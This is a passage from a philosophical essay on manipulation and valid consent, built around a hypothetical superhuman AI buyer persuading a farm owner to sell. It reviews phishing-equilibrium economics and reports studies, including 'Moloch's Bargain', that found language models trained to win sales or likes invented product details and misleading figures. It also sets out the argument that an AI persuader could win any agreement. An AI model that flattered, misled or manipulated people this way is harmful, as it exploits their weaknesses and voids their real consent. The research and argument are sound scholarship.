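Other philosophers focus on the state of mind that the manipulator produces. Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. Claudia Mills similarly described manipulators as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill added that falling short of the ideals is typically not in the person's interest. One example of a manipulator is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs, groundless suspicion and misplaced rage.

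These philosophers disagree about which ideals matter. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own, so a zealot who spreads fears he sincerely shares is not manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna uses objective ideals. The influencer's own ideals are hard to apply when the influencer is an AI system, because it may have no opinion about how much a farmer should fear a flood.

The trickery account also leaves out cases in which nobody comes to believe or feel anything faulty. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a terrible cook, Mark, who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." She may be right to believe him. Klenk also mentions a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where children will reach for it. The manager wants them to eat salad and has no wish to make their reasoning worse.

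Mark's case suggests that manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it and could say no, but she takes it because refusing would be awkward. Pressure explains nagging and guilt trips but not misdirection, which exerts no pressure, and most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. Joel Rudinow and others therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That definition covers nearly all the examples, but it does not explain why people use one word for two such different things.

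Noggle tried to supply the explanation in 2025. On his new account, manipulating people means influencing them by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, as when parents who think a new phone is a bad idea buy it anyway to stop the nagging. Version 3 could involve both mistakes. The flattery might make the deadline seem more important than it was, or the owner might think £0.8m was too little but sign anyway because she could not face another evening of talk.

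Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works through akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, and there seem to be exceptions. A parent who buys her nagging child a phone because she decides a week of peace is worth the price has made no mistake, yet the child has still manipulated her. It is also unclear whether mistakes are bad in the way manipulation is. People usually feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but they don't feel that way about most of their errors.

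### Carelessness, and the claim that there is no boundary

Klenk thinks that all of these accounts are wrong to focus on what the manipulator tries to do to the other person. He focuses on what the manipulator fails to care about. To avoid manipulating, an influencer must use a method that reveals reasons to the other person, and must be disposed to choose a different method if it did not. A method reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to act on good reasons because she recognises them, and a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument can. Klenk compares the manipulator to a bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who does not care whether what he says is true.

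This explains why the nagging child, the cafeteria manager and the insincere candidate all seem manipulative. It does not require anyone to be selfless. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the aims of everyone who sees it, as long as he wants the poster to work by informing them.

The hardest case for Klenk is a salesman on commission who tells customers only relevant truths because the truth sells best in his trade, but who would lie if lying sold more. On Klenk's account, the salesman manipulates every customer. That is a fair description of his character, but his customers have nothing to complain about. Klenk can accept this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. He says that lovers may manipulate each other innocently and that parents often manipulate small children.

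In his 2025 book, Cohen goes further and denies that any definition will work. He thinks that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, which applies to an influence more or less strongly depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples. The central metaphor is operating a person like a mechanism. It fits better the more an influence gets into someone's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects she does not want, and departs from what we would expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary, and there is no clear line between manipulation and other influence. Cohen adds that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems typically bad only because people think of the extreme cases.

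If Cohen is right, deciding whether the farm sale involved manipulation cannot settle whether the sale was valid. Manipulation comes in degrees, but the sale either transferred the land or did not, so someone would have to say how much manipulation is too much for a valid sale. The encyclopedia makes a related point about his view of badness, that a neutral definition still leaves open what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

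### Whether an AI without intentions can manipulate

Most accounts of manipulation mention an intention, an aim or an attitude, and a machine may have none of these. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that manipulation is the wrong concept for much of how algorithms select posts and advertisements, because often nobody can identify a manipulative intention or attitude behind it.

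It is unclear how much intention manipulation requires, even in humans. Marcia Baron has noted that it sounds strange to apologize for manipulating someone by accident. But Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that seems to be why she sends them, though she has no conscious wish to cause guilt. If Joan manipulates her relatives, then manipulation does not require a conscious plan.

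Jessica Pepp and three colleagues build on this case in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. They begin with definitions such as Barnhill's, which describe only the effect on the person. These definitions would allow machines to manipulate, but they would also count some accidental influences as manipulation. Suppose that Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks and mistakes a thin streak of mud on the pavement for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it does not manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that an influence is manipulation only if the thing that exerts it behaves as it does partly because such behaviour tends to have that influence. The mud does not meet this condition, since Jane's fear of cracks plays no part in why it looks like one. Joan does meet it, since she sends presents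 because they cause guilt. So does Facebook's advertising algorithm, which places an advertisement in someone's feed because it is likely to get a click.

The same chapter considers two other options. One is to treat talk of manipulative machines as loose but useful, like saying that a thermometer "tells" us the temperature. The other, which the four philosophers tentatively favour, is to revise the concept of manipulation so that it covers whatever we have reason to guard against.

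Sven Nyholm, in another chapter, is more reluctant to say that machines manipulate. He regards manipulativeness as a vice, and he thinks only a moral agent who can answer for its conduct can have a vice. He thinks no technology of 2022 was such an agent. But he allows that a machine could treat people in a "manipulation-like" way, just as a robot can have emotional facial expressions without feeling anything. It could also belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates people in the full sense, even if the machine does most of the manipulating.

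In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022), Michael Klenk separates manipulative behaviour, which is what an influencer does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what the victim does. He defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. On this view, Othello's jealousy would still have been a product of manipulation if Iago had been a robot, but not if it had come from a bad dream, even though Othello would have been just as wrong about his wife.

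Klenk and Pepp and colleagues offer the more useful approach to questions about consent, because the doubt is about the owner's agreement, not the buyer's character. The AI buyer flatters the owner because flattery tends to produce signatures, so it easily meets the condition in the mud example. A drawback of Klenk's account is that it needs a list of injustices. If flattery is not on the list, version 3 is not a case of manipulation, and we must again ask Gibert's question about which rights the owner has. Nyholm's account is most helpful on responsibility. If a company runs the buyer, the company is part of the team that did the manipulating, and it cannot avoid answering for the sale by blaming its software.

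### Verdicts on the farm sale

None of these philosophers discussed the farm sale, but their definitions imply the following answers about whether the buyer manipulated the owner.

| Manipulation is... | 1. Full records | 2. Slanted truths | 3. Flattery and deadline | 4. Invented records | 5. Months of talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| influence that bypasses reason | No | No | No | No | Only if it conditioned her |
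| hidden influence | No, on the usual reading | Yes, unless she could easily see the slant | Only if she missed the tactics | Yes | Yes, if she did not see it changing her |
| non-rational influence | No | Yes, if the arrangement swayed her | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if affection swayed her |
| influence that fails to track reasons | Yes, if it cared only that the records worked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it cared only about the sale |
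| turning agency against itself | No | Yes, if it meant to mislead her | Yes | Yes | Only if she responded worse to her reasons |
| trickery | No | Yes, if it meant to distort her estimate | Yes, if it stirred excessive pride or hurry | Yes | Only if her new wish is faulty |
| pressure | No | No | Probably, through the deadline | No | Only if she feared losing a friend |
| an induced mistake | No | Yes, if her estimate was wrong | Yes | Yes | Only if her new wish is a mistake |
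| careless influence | Yes, if it would have used them even had they shown her nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if any method would have done |
| a matter of degree | Hardly | Somewhat | Largely | Largely | Largely |

Version 4 is a problem for two accounts that handle version 3 well. The owner who reads forged records reasons soundly from what seems to be evidence, so it is unclear that the influence on her is non-rational, and nobody pressures her. A philosopher who relied on either account alone might have to uphold a sale based on forgery while rejecting one based on flattery. Anyone who uses these accounts to judge consent therefore has to add a separate rule about deception.

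In version 5, several of the answers depend on whether the owner's new wish to stop farming is a mistake. We can't check a wish the way we can check an estimate of flood risk against a river. Someone who loves farming at fifty and is tired of it at fifty-one need not have been wrong at either age. Accounts based on a fault in the result are therefore of little help with a persuader that changes what people want, and to apply those based on the method, we would need to know what happened during months of conversation.

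### From manipulation to invalid consent

Even if the buyer manipulated the owner in version 3, the argument needs further premises to show that she still owns the farm. They are roughly as follows.

1. The buyer obtained the owner's agreement by manipulating her.
2. Manipulation gets around a person's own reasoning, or corrupts it.
3. An agreement transfers a right only if it comes from the person's own uncorrupted reasoning.
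4. So the owner's agreement did not transfer the farm.

The second premise is false on some of the accounts above. Gorin's schemer and the salesman who is honest because it is profitable both give you only good reasons. Anyone who uses the argument must therefore choose a definition on which manipulation always damages reasoning, such as Renzo's or Noggle's.

The third premise is even harder to defend, because very few contracts would be valid if bad reasoning alone spoiled consent. People often agree to things out of vanity, boredom or bad temper. A man who buys a boat to feel important has reasoned badly, but the boat is his and the seller may keep the money.

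A defender could say that it matters who caused the bad reasoning. The boat buyer fooled himself, whereas someone else manipulated the farm's owner. But the fault apparently has to lie with the party who gains the right, or that party must at least know about it. If her sister had flattered her into selling, and the buyer had known nothing about it and paid a normal price, most people would let the buyer keep the land. The flattery also has to make a difference, since it did not produce her agreement if she would have sold anyway.

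Even with these additions, the premise rules out too much. Hardly anyone thinks that the customer who paid more for a sweater because he saw the suits first is entitled to a refund. The obvious remedy is to borrow the test of resistance that the force-or-fraud view uses to separate lies from salesmanship. We can reasonably expect a customer to notice that a sweater is expensive, even after he has seen the suits, but we could not expect the owner to resist a buyer that had worked out exactly which praise, at which moment, would get her to sign.

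The repaired premise says that an agreement fails if the party who gains by it caused a defect in the other party's reasoning, the other party would not have agreed without the defect, and she could not reasonably be expected to have resisted. On this premise, version 3 is invalid when the persuader is superhuman but may well be valid when the persuader is an ordinary estate agent. That seems reasonable, though it means that the same words could produce a good title or a bad one depending on who says them. The argument no longer depends on the word "manipulation". Barnhill has recommended a similar approach for applied ethics in general, which is to find the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether it is a problem, without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

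One objection to the repaired argument is that manipulated people still act voluntarily. Jongepier and Klenk report that several philosophers hold this view. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the owner in version 4 also acts voluntarily in that sense, and her agreement still fails.

Manipulation can be justified and still make consent invalid, which answers the other objection, that manipulation is sometimes right. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If he had manipulated her into signing a permit to search her flat, he might have been justified, but the permit could still be invalid.

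### A persuader whose method has no flaw

Every account that defines manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning depends on a flaw. Hidden influence must escape her notice, trickery must leave her with a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure must make her worse off if she refuses. Renzo requires that she respond badly to her reasons, and Noggle requires that she make a mistake. The repaired argument also depends on a flaw, because it starts from a defect the buyer caused.

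Now suppose that the buyer tells the owner at the start that it wants her farm and will try to persuade her. It gives her the complete flood records. It has also learned that she keeps the farm mainly out of loyalty to her late father, and it finds a genuine letter in a public archive in which he wrote that he hoped his daughter would sell up and see the world. It shows her the letter, lets her have it authenticated, and leaves her alone for a month. She decides that the farm means less to her than it did, and that £0.8m is enough. The buyer hid nothing, and she has made no mistake that anyone can point to. A gifted human buyer might have done the same, but only if he had happened to find the letter. A superhuman persuader could search for the equivalent of the letter in every sale.

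This would count as manipulation only on Gorin's and Klenk's accounts, because of the buyer's reason for choosing the letter. It is hard to see how that reason could void the sale. Suppose two buyers show the same owner the same records and the same letter, but only one of them would have withdrawn if the letter had proved misleading. The owner has the same information, thinks the same thoughts and makes the same decision in both cases, so if the first sale is valid, the second is too.

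The second buyer's carelessness does matter to other owners. If it repeats the sale ten thousand times, it will use genuine letters on the owners they persuade, and flattery or forgery wherever those work better. The fact that one sale was sound would therefore be no evidence that the next one will be.

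## The view that competitive markets exploit people's weaknesses

A buyer that keeps whichever methods get signatures may end up using flattery and forgery even though nobody planned it. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the Nobel Prize-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition selects sellers' methods in much the same way. They admire free markets and accept that most businesspeople follow the rules, but they think the competition that brings people what they want also routinely brings them manipulation and deception.

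### From weakness to equilibrium

In an interview with the IMF, Akerlof traced the argument to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who told him that psychologists think of people as error-prone machines and try to find the errors. The basic idea in economics is equilibrium, which means that if there is a profit to be made, somebody will make it. Akerlof and Shiller combined the two ideas to argue that people have weaknesses that lead them to choose badly, and that when a bad choice is profitable for others, one of the many firms looking for profits will exploit the weakness.

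*Phishing for Phools* compares competitive markets to supermarket checkouts. The queues are usually about the same length because each arriving shopper joins the shortest one. Businesspeople looking for investments likewise take the best opportunities first, until nothing unusually profitable remains. If exploiting customers' weaknesses offers an unusual profit, someone will do it. The result is a "phishing equilibrium", in which firms have taken every profitable chance to exploit a weakness.

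Phishing, in their sense, means getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own. They call the victims "phools" and distinguish two kinds. Informational phools act on misleading claims, like a house buyer who hears that an old house needs only a few easy repairs. Psychological phools may have correct information but let emotion overrule common sense, or misread the facts because of a cognitive bias. Sunstein, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, gives the example of someone who thinks property prices must rise for the next twenty years because they rose for the last twenty. In the farm sale, the flatterer in version 3 needs a psychological phool, and the forger in version 4 needs an informational one.

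The book's first example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls. It puts outlets in airports and shopping malls, where passers-by will smell the rolls, and its calorie counts are available but hard to find. Akerlof and Shiller argue that if Cinnabon had not existed, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea. "The free-market system exploits our weaknesses automatically," they write, in a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *Phools and Their Money*.

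Competition can also corrupt firms that used to be honest. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default, spent most of a century building a reputation for accuracy. Akerlof told the IMF that in the past, banks would not switch agencies because of a low rating. Once finance became more competitive, agencies lost customers when they gave low ratings, while investors still trusted the ratings. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and when investors found out, the 2008 crash followed.

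### Why an honest rival may win no customers

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, models how an honest firm can fail, even though it could apparently profit by exposing the trick and taking its rivals' customers. The book came out nine years later, and Prospect's reviewer complained that it does not explore whether firms can succeed by behaving better.

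The model is about add-ons, such as a printer's ink, a hotel's parking or a bank's penalty fees. In a survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. In the model, each firm sets one price for the basic product and another for the add-on, and it can either hide the add-on's price or advertise it at no cost. Naive buyers compare only the basic prices. Informed buyers expect a hidden price to be high, and can make an effort in advance to avoid needing the add-on.

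Suppose that a product costs £100 to make. Its add-on costs nothing to supply and sells for £40, the most that firms can charge before customers rebel. Half the buyers are naive, and the rest avoid the add-on at a cost of £10 in time and trouble. A firm then earns an average of £20 per customer from the add-on, and competition forces it to give that money back through a lower basic price:

£100 − 0.5 × £40 = £80.

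An honest rival offers the product for £100 with the add-on included.

| Buyer | Basic price | Add-on | Trouble of avoiding it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | £80 | £40 | – | £120 |
| Informed | £80 | – | £10 | £90 |
| Anyone who goes to the honest rival | £100 | £0 | – | £100 |

The rival now advertises that everyone else charges £40 for the add-on. A naive buyer who misses the advertisement sees £100 against £80 and goes elsewhere. A buyer who understands it is now informed, so she also goes elsewhere, avoids the add-on and bears £90 instead of £100. To win her, the rival would have to charge less than £90 and lose more than £10 on every sale. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching a customer about the trick makes her less profitable to every firm, so no firm has a reason to do it, even when advertising is free.

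The result depends on how many buyers are naive. Write *c* for the cost of the product, *a* for the price of the add-on, *e* for the cost of avoiding it and *n* for the naive share. With perfect competition, the basic price is *c* − *na*, so an informed buyer bears *c* − *na* + *e*. This beats an honest price of *c* whenever *na* is greater than *e*, or

*n* > *e* / *a*.

In the example, hiding survives as long as more than 10/40, or 25 per cent, of buyers are naive. If only 20 per cent were, the basic price would be £92 and informed buyers would bear £102, so they would all move to the honest rival at £100. The formula also implies that hiding can survive with fewer naive buyers when the add-on is easier to avoid, because informed buyers who can avoid it easily do well out of the arrangement and have no reason to leave.

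The firms make no extra profit from this. Each naive buyer overpays by £20, which funds a £20 discount for an informed buyer, who wastes half of it avoiding the add-on. *Phorced to phish*, another formal analysis, also finds that a phishing equilibrium can benefit consumers, though in this example it benefits the informed buyers, who need the least help.

It is not clear whether the naive buyer validly agreed to pay the £40. In the model, she sees the price before she pays it, but too late to avoid it for £10, like a hotel guest who learns about the parking fee when she arrives with her car. A defender of the force-or-fraud view would probably let the charge stand, because nobody lied to her. Under the stricter argument about reasoning, her consent depends on whether the firm caused a mistake without which she would not have agreed. Without the mistake, she would still have bought the product,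 as informed buyers do, but not the add-on. So if her consent was invalid, it was invalid only for the £40, not the £80. The firm could plead that it would have had no customers if it had been honest, but that affects how much we should blame it, not what she agreed to.

### Who decides what people really want

Kling, an economist, objects that Akerlof and Shiller give no objective way to tell satisfying a want from manipulating it. He argues that customers know cinnamon rolls are unhealthy, and that most people who walk past a Cinnabon do not stop. He also questions whether the company should be faulted for opening shops in busy places and filling them with an appealing smell.

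Akerlof and Shiller's test is whether people make decisions that "no one could possibly want", which they think happens often. They explain such decisions by distinguishing what would really make people's lives better from the "monkey-on-the-shoulder" tastes that often determine what they choose. Strether (2015), in *Angling for Dollars*, gives the example of smoking, where these tastes lead people to smoke even though nobody wants cancer. Strether likes the book but finds its definition of phishing weak, and notes that Shiller gave a tighter one in a 2013 talk. In that talk, Shiller defined phishing as professional behaviour by large organisations, designed to exploit consumers' psychological or informational weaknesses.

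The test identifies bad outcomes, but a reasonable choice can also turn out badly, because anyone who takes a risk accepts some chance of a result that nobody could want. If the farm's owner had refused every offer and the river had then ruined her, her ruin would not show that someone had phished her into staying.

Hidden charges are easier to judge because we need no theory of a person's real tastes. The naive buyer wants the same product as the informed buyer and would rather keep the extra £30. Similarly, Sunstein's review mentions gym members who choose expensive monthly contracts when paying per visit would save them money. Version 3 of the farm sale also fits, since the owner accepts £0.2m less than the farm was worth to her by her own figures. Cinnabon does not fit, because its customers know roughly what they are buying. Version 5 is an even harder case for Akerlof and Shiller, because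 the owner prefers £0.8m to the farm after months of conversation, and they would have to say whether her love of farming or her wish to leave is the monkey.

Kling also points out that if markets exploited every weakness, it would be sensible not to trade at all. But most exchanges benefit both sides, and the book gives no criteria for predicting which markets will be bad. Gabaix and Laibson's formula, however, supplies a criterion for one kind of phishing. Kling does accept that most people know too little about finance to choose a mortgage well and are open to exploitation.

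Sarah Skwire's complaint that the charge of phishing lets experts overrule ordinary people is partly about what should be done if the charge is true. A reviewer for the John Locke Foundation makes the same complaint and calls it a fallacy to think that people who choose badly for themselves will choose well once the government lets them choose for others. The reviewer's example is the state lottery, which the public's supposed protectors run themselves. According to a Cato Institute review, Akerlof and Shiller admit that companies can phish regulators too, but do not explain how to prevent it.

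These are good reasons to distrust some remedies, but they do not show that the exploitation is imaginary. Some remedies, such as requiring firms to state the full price, also leave ordinary people free to judge for themselves what to buy.

### Whether markets cure their own tricks

Thornton (2016), in *Review Essay*, argues from the Austrian school of economics that phishing is not an equilibrium, because other entrepreneurs undo the tricks. Firms have reputations to protect, many offer warranties or refunds, and customers read each other's reviews. Akerlof and Shiller praise the publisher of *Consumer Reports* and the Better Business Bureau as heroes, but Thornton notes that these are private institutions, so their existence counts against the theory. He blames the failure of the rating agencies on government, which rewarded banks for holding highly rated securities and protected the approved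 agencies from competitors. Florian Bon, a more sympathetic reviewer, also thinks that ratings make phishing harder, since travellers can avoid a hotel that 567 former guests have given an average of 2.5 out of 10.

Reviews work less well against a hidden charge than against a dirty hotel. Someone who reads about the £40 add-on in a review becomes an informed buyer, and informed buyers still prefer the firm that charges £80. Reviews would end the practice only if they reached enough people to bring the share of naive buyers below a quarter. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which AI sellers had reputations to protect, and they still deceived customers to some extent. The amount of deception was similar whether the sellers were under pressure from higher fees, a price war or debt.

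Gabaix and Laibson agree with Thornton that particular tricks fade. They cite evidence that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they stay with a bank, and they expect each new fee to become cheaper and better known over time. But new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. Noahpinion's *Book review* (2017) similarly interprets Akerlof and Shiller as saying that companies always look for new ways to trick people, so some deception is always present. If so, Thornton could be right about every trick he mentions but wrong that the market is free of deception.

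The Cato review adds that people who do their own negotiating become better at it. It discusses *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 American case. Organ had learned that the War of 1812 was over and bought a large quantity of tobacco from Laidlaw, who had not heard the news. The price then soared. The Supreme Court held that Organ had no duty to volunteer what he knew. Akerlof and Shiller think this principle gives people a licence to phish. The review asks why Laidlaw did not wait to find out why Organ wanted so much tobacco.

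That advice is fair for a tobacco merchant, who will make many more sales. But most farm owners sell only once, so they cannot use what they learned in a later sale. Practice would not help them much anyway against a buyer that persuades better than any human.

### When software looks for the weaknesses

Akerlof and Shiller wrote that advertisers use statistical tests to see what works, and compared this to oil companies using geology to decide where to drill. But testing is expensive, so human sellers in 2015 could usually afford to look only for weaknesses that many people share, such as a liking for the smell of cinnamon. Finding a weakness that only one farmer had would seldom have been worth the expense.

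AI changes the argument mainly by making people's weaknesses cheaper to find. The owner would at first have accepted no less than £1m, so the buyer saves £200,000 by getting her to accept £800,000. If the buyer had to pay researchers £300,000 to learn what would move her, it would do better to offer her £1m without manipulating her. If software can learn the same thing for £300, the buyer gains £199,700 by persuading her. In a phishing equilibrium, the only weaknesses left unexploited are those that cost more to exploit than they yield, so cheaper search would make many more private weaknesses profitable to exploit.

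Researchers have begun to train agents for this kind of search. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a sales agent that learns to find the most that buyers will pay while negotiating with several of them at once, with no prior information about the market. Finding someone's reservation price is an ordinary part of bargaining and is not in itself manipulation, but it does show the agent how much more it could gain by changing that price.

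Competition could still protect the owner. A second buyer who valued the farm at £3m might offer her £1.5m, and she would need no expertise to see that this is better than £0.8m. But the hidden add-on works because naive buyers do not compare its price, so a skilled persuader would focus on terms that sellers seldom compare, or get the owner to sign before anyone else could bid.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

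El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training an AI system to win customers makes it less honest. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract likes on social media. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products listed on Amazon. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the product's description. Another AI system then played twenty customers with different personalities, each of whom chose between the pitches.

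El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The simpler method trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. The other method also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. Neither method rewarded lying. The models then wrote pitches for new products, and a separate AI system checked these for misrepresentation.

One product was a Garmin watch case. The untrained model did not mention the material. After the simpler training, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the other training it mentioned soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the description.

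The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, and the share containing misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. With the other method, they won 55.9% of the time and the share rose to 2.60%. This 14% rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. Three checks of the untrained model's pitches found misrepresentation in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them, so the rise is smaller than the variation between checks.

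Other results are stronger. When El and Zou replaced the personalities with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the second method raised Llama's misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, well outside the variation between checks. On social media, the same method made Qwen's posts more popular and raised the share that contained invented figures from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular on that task, but its invented figures became less common. In the original sales task, Qwen became more deceptive but sold hardly any more. Training for success often made the models less honest, but dishonesty did not always explain their success.

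El and Zou also showed pairs of descriptions to human volunteers, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. But the volunteers were not spending their own money, and the test did not measure whether the descriptions they preferred were the misleading ones. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can check claims and punish a seller who invents them.

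Later work is mixed on how far the effect generalises. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training for persuasion alone can produce misbehaviour, even without instructions to misbehave, and that safeguards can reduce it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warned of the risk of companies training such agents to maximise financial gain. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by contrast, a short run of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in deception, and training for honesty made the model lie less often.

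Some agents deceive without special training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated businesses whose AI agents emailed one another. Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6% were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when their stock was low or when they had just received a misaligned email themselves. More capable models were no more honest than weaker ones.

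Lying more does not always help an agent win, which limits how much lying competition would select for. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived by default, and explicit permission to deceive made them lie more without winning more often. In longer contests, one group of models won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66% of the time when the instructions allowed it. A buyer competing for farms might therefore learn to lie sparingly, when a lie would decide the sale.

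In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition between AI companies works in the opposite direction, because the pressure to release new models has given them powerful incentives to build better tools for making AI systems behave as intended. That may well be true of how an AI system treats its paying customers. But in the farm sale, the paying customer is the company that runs the buyer, and it may be content with a system that faithfully gets it farms for less than they are worth to their owners.

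## The view that consent means nothing if the persuader could win any answer

On the views so far, a sale can be rejected only if the buyer made a threat, told a lie, caused the owner to make a mistake or exploited a weakness. The buyer did none of these things in the sale that depended on the father's letter. According to an argument from AI safety, there is still reason to doubt that sale, because such a skilled buyer could have got the owner to agree to almost anything.

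1. By some method, the persuader can get this person to agree to any proposal, whether it is good or bad for her.
2. If so, her agreement by that method depends on what the persuader wants and not on the proposal's merits.
3. Agreement transfers a right only if it depends at least partly on how well the proposal fits the person's own interests and values.
4. So agreement reached by that method transfers nothing.

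The third premise depends on the purpose of consent, which is to let an owner control her land by accepting some proposals and refusing others. If she would accept any proposal, asking her does not protect that control. The premise does not require her to choose wisely. The man who bought a boat to feel important had a silly reason, but he would have refused a boat that made him look ridiculous.

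### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In *Hacking humans*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) listed three things it might mean for an AI to "hack" a human: getting him to do a particular thing, changing what he values, or overwhelming his independence so completely that he becomes an extension of the AI. A commenter called Dagon asked how this differed from what a charismatic person does. Armstrong answered that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a quiet, rational chat of twenty minutes, distrust a speech that whips up a mob, and call it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days and nights while repeating the same message. But an AI might get the results of brainwashing from a twenty-minute chat like that.

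Dagon doubted that effectiveness was the only thing people minded. Armstrong agreed, but thought it played a part. He gave the example of conservative parents who fear university mainly because students tend to come back with different values. When Dagon asked when such influence is bad, Armstrong answered that if an AI can convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, those conditions do too little to limit its power, and the process is unlikely to lead people to the truth.

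Armstrong was writing about beliefs, but his answer applies to bargains too. The conditions might require the buyer to tell no lies, make no threats and give the owner a month to think. If the buyer can meet all three and still get her to sign whatever it wants, the conditions do not protect her. This is a serious problem for the force-or-fraud view, which includes only the first two.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, has argued that this power may be easier to build than to resist. A machine can learn to change someone's mind by trial and error, because it can easily check whether it has succeeded, but there is no such check for protecting her, because nobody knows exactly how to tell manipulation from useful information. She could stop talking to other people, but she would lose the conversations that help people improve their values. Dai also thinks a well-meaning AI could accidentally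 do similar damage by producing moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

### What a yes is worth as evidence

Part of the argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that half of the deals people offer the owner are good for her. With ordinary buyers, she accepts 70% of the good deals and 20% of the bad ones. If she accepts a deal, the chance that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%.

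Now suppose that a superhuman persuader gets her to accept 98% of good deals and 95% of bad ones. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49 / 0.965 ≈ 51%.

Anyone who didn't know her answer would have put the chance of a good deal at 50%, so her yes is almost worthless as evidence. This happens because the persuader's skill works nearly as well for bad deals as for good ones. Persuasive skill alone would not cause it. If the persuader got 98% of good deals accepted but still only 20% of bad ones, her yes would make a good deal 83% likely, which is higher than with ordinary buyers.

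Her refusals would still mean something. The chance that the deal was good is 27% when she turns down an ordinary buyer and 29% when she turns down the superhuman persuader. But she refuses 55% of ordinary buyers' offers and only 3.5% of the persuader's.

The example also unduly favours the persuader, because it assumes that half of the deals are good whoever offers them, when buyers choose what to offer. Suppose that a buyer values the land at £3m and can offer either £1.2m, which is good for the owner, or £0.8m, which is bad. The buyer gains £1.8m if she accepts the higher offer and £2.2m if she accepts the lower one.

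| Buyer | Expected gain from offering £1.2m | Expected gain from offering £0.8m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 × £1.8m = £1.26m | 0.20 × £2.2m = £0.44m |
| Superhuman persuader | 0.98 × £1.8m = £1.76m | 0.95 × £2.2m = £2.09m |

A seller's ability to refuse used to protect her mainly by discouraging people from making bad offers, so an ordinary buyer does better by offering her a good deal. A persuader that could get her to accept any offer does better by offering a bad one, and if it follows its interest, every deal she accepts from it will be bad.

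None of this yet shows that her agreement is invalid. People can validly agree to bad deals, and a gambler's consent to a bet is no evidence that the bet favours him. But the numbers do limit what other people may infer from her signature. A company would be wrong to cite ten thousand signed contracts as proof that the sellers had done well, even if every contract were valid.

### Freedom and unchecked power

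Republican political philosophers, who trace their idea of freedom to ancient Rome, hold that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. Philip Pettit writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes. She can speak only because he allows it, so on the republican view she is not free.

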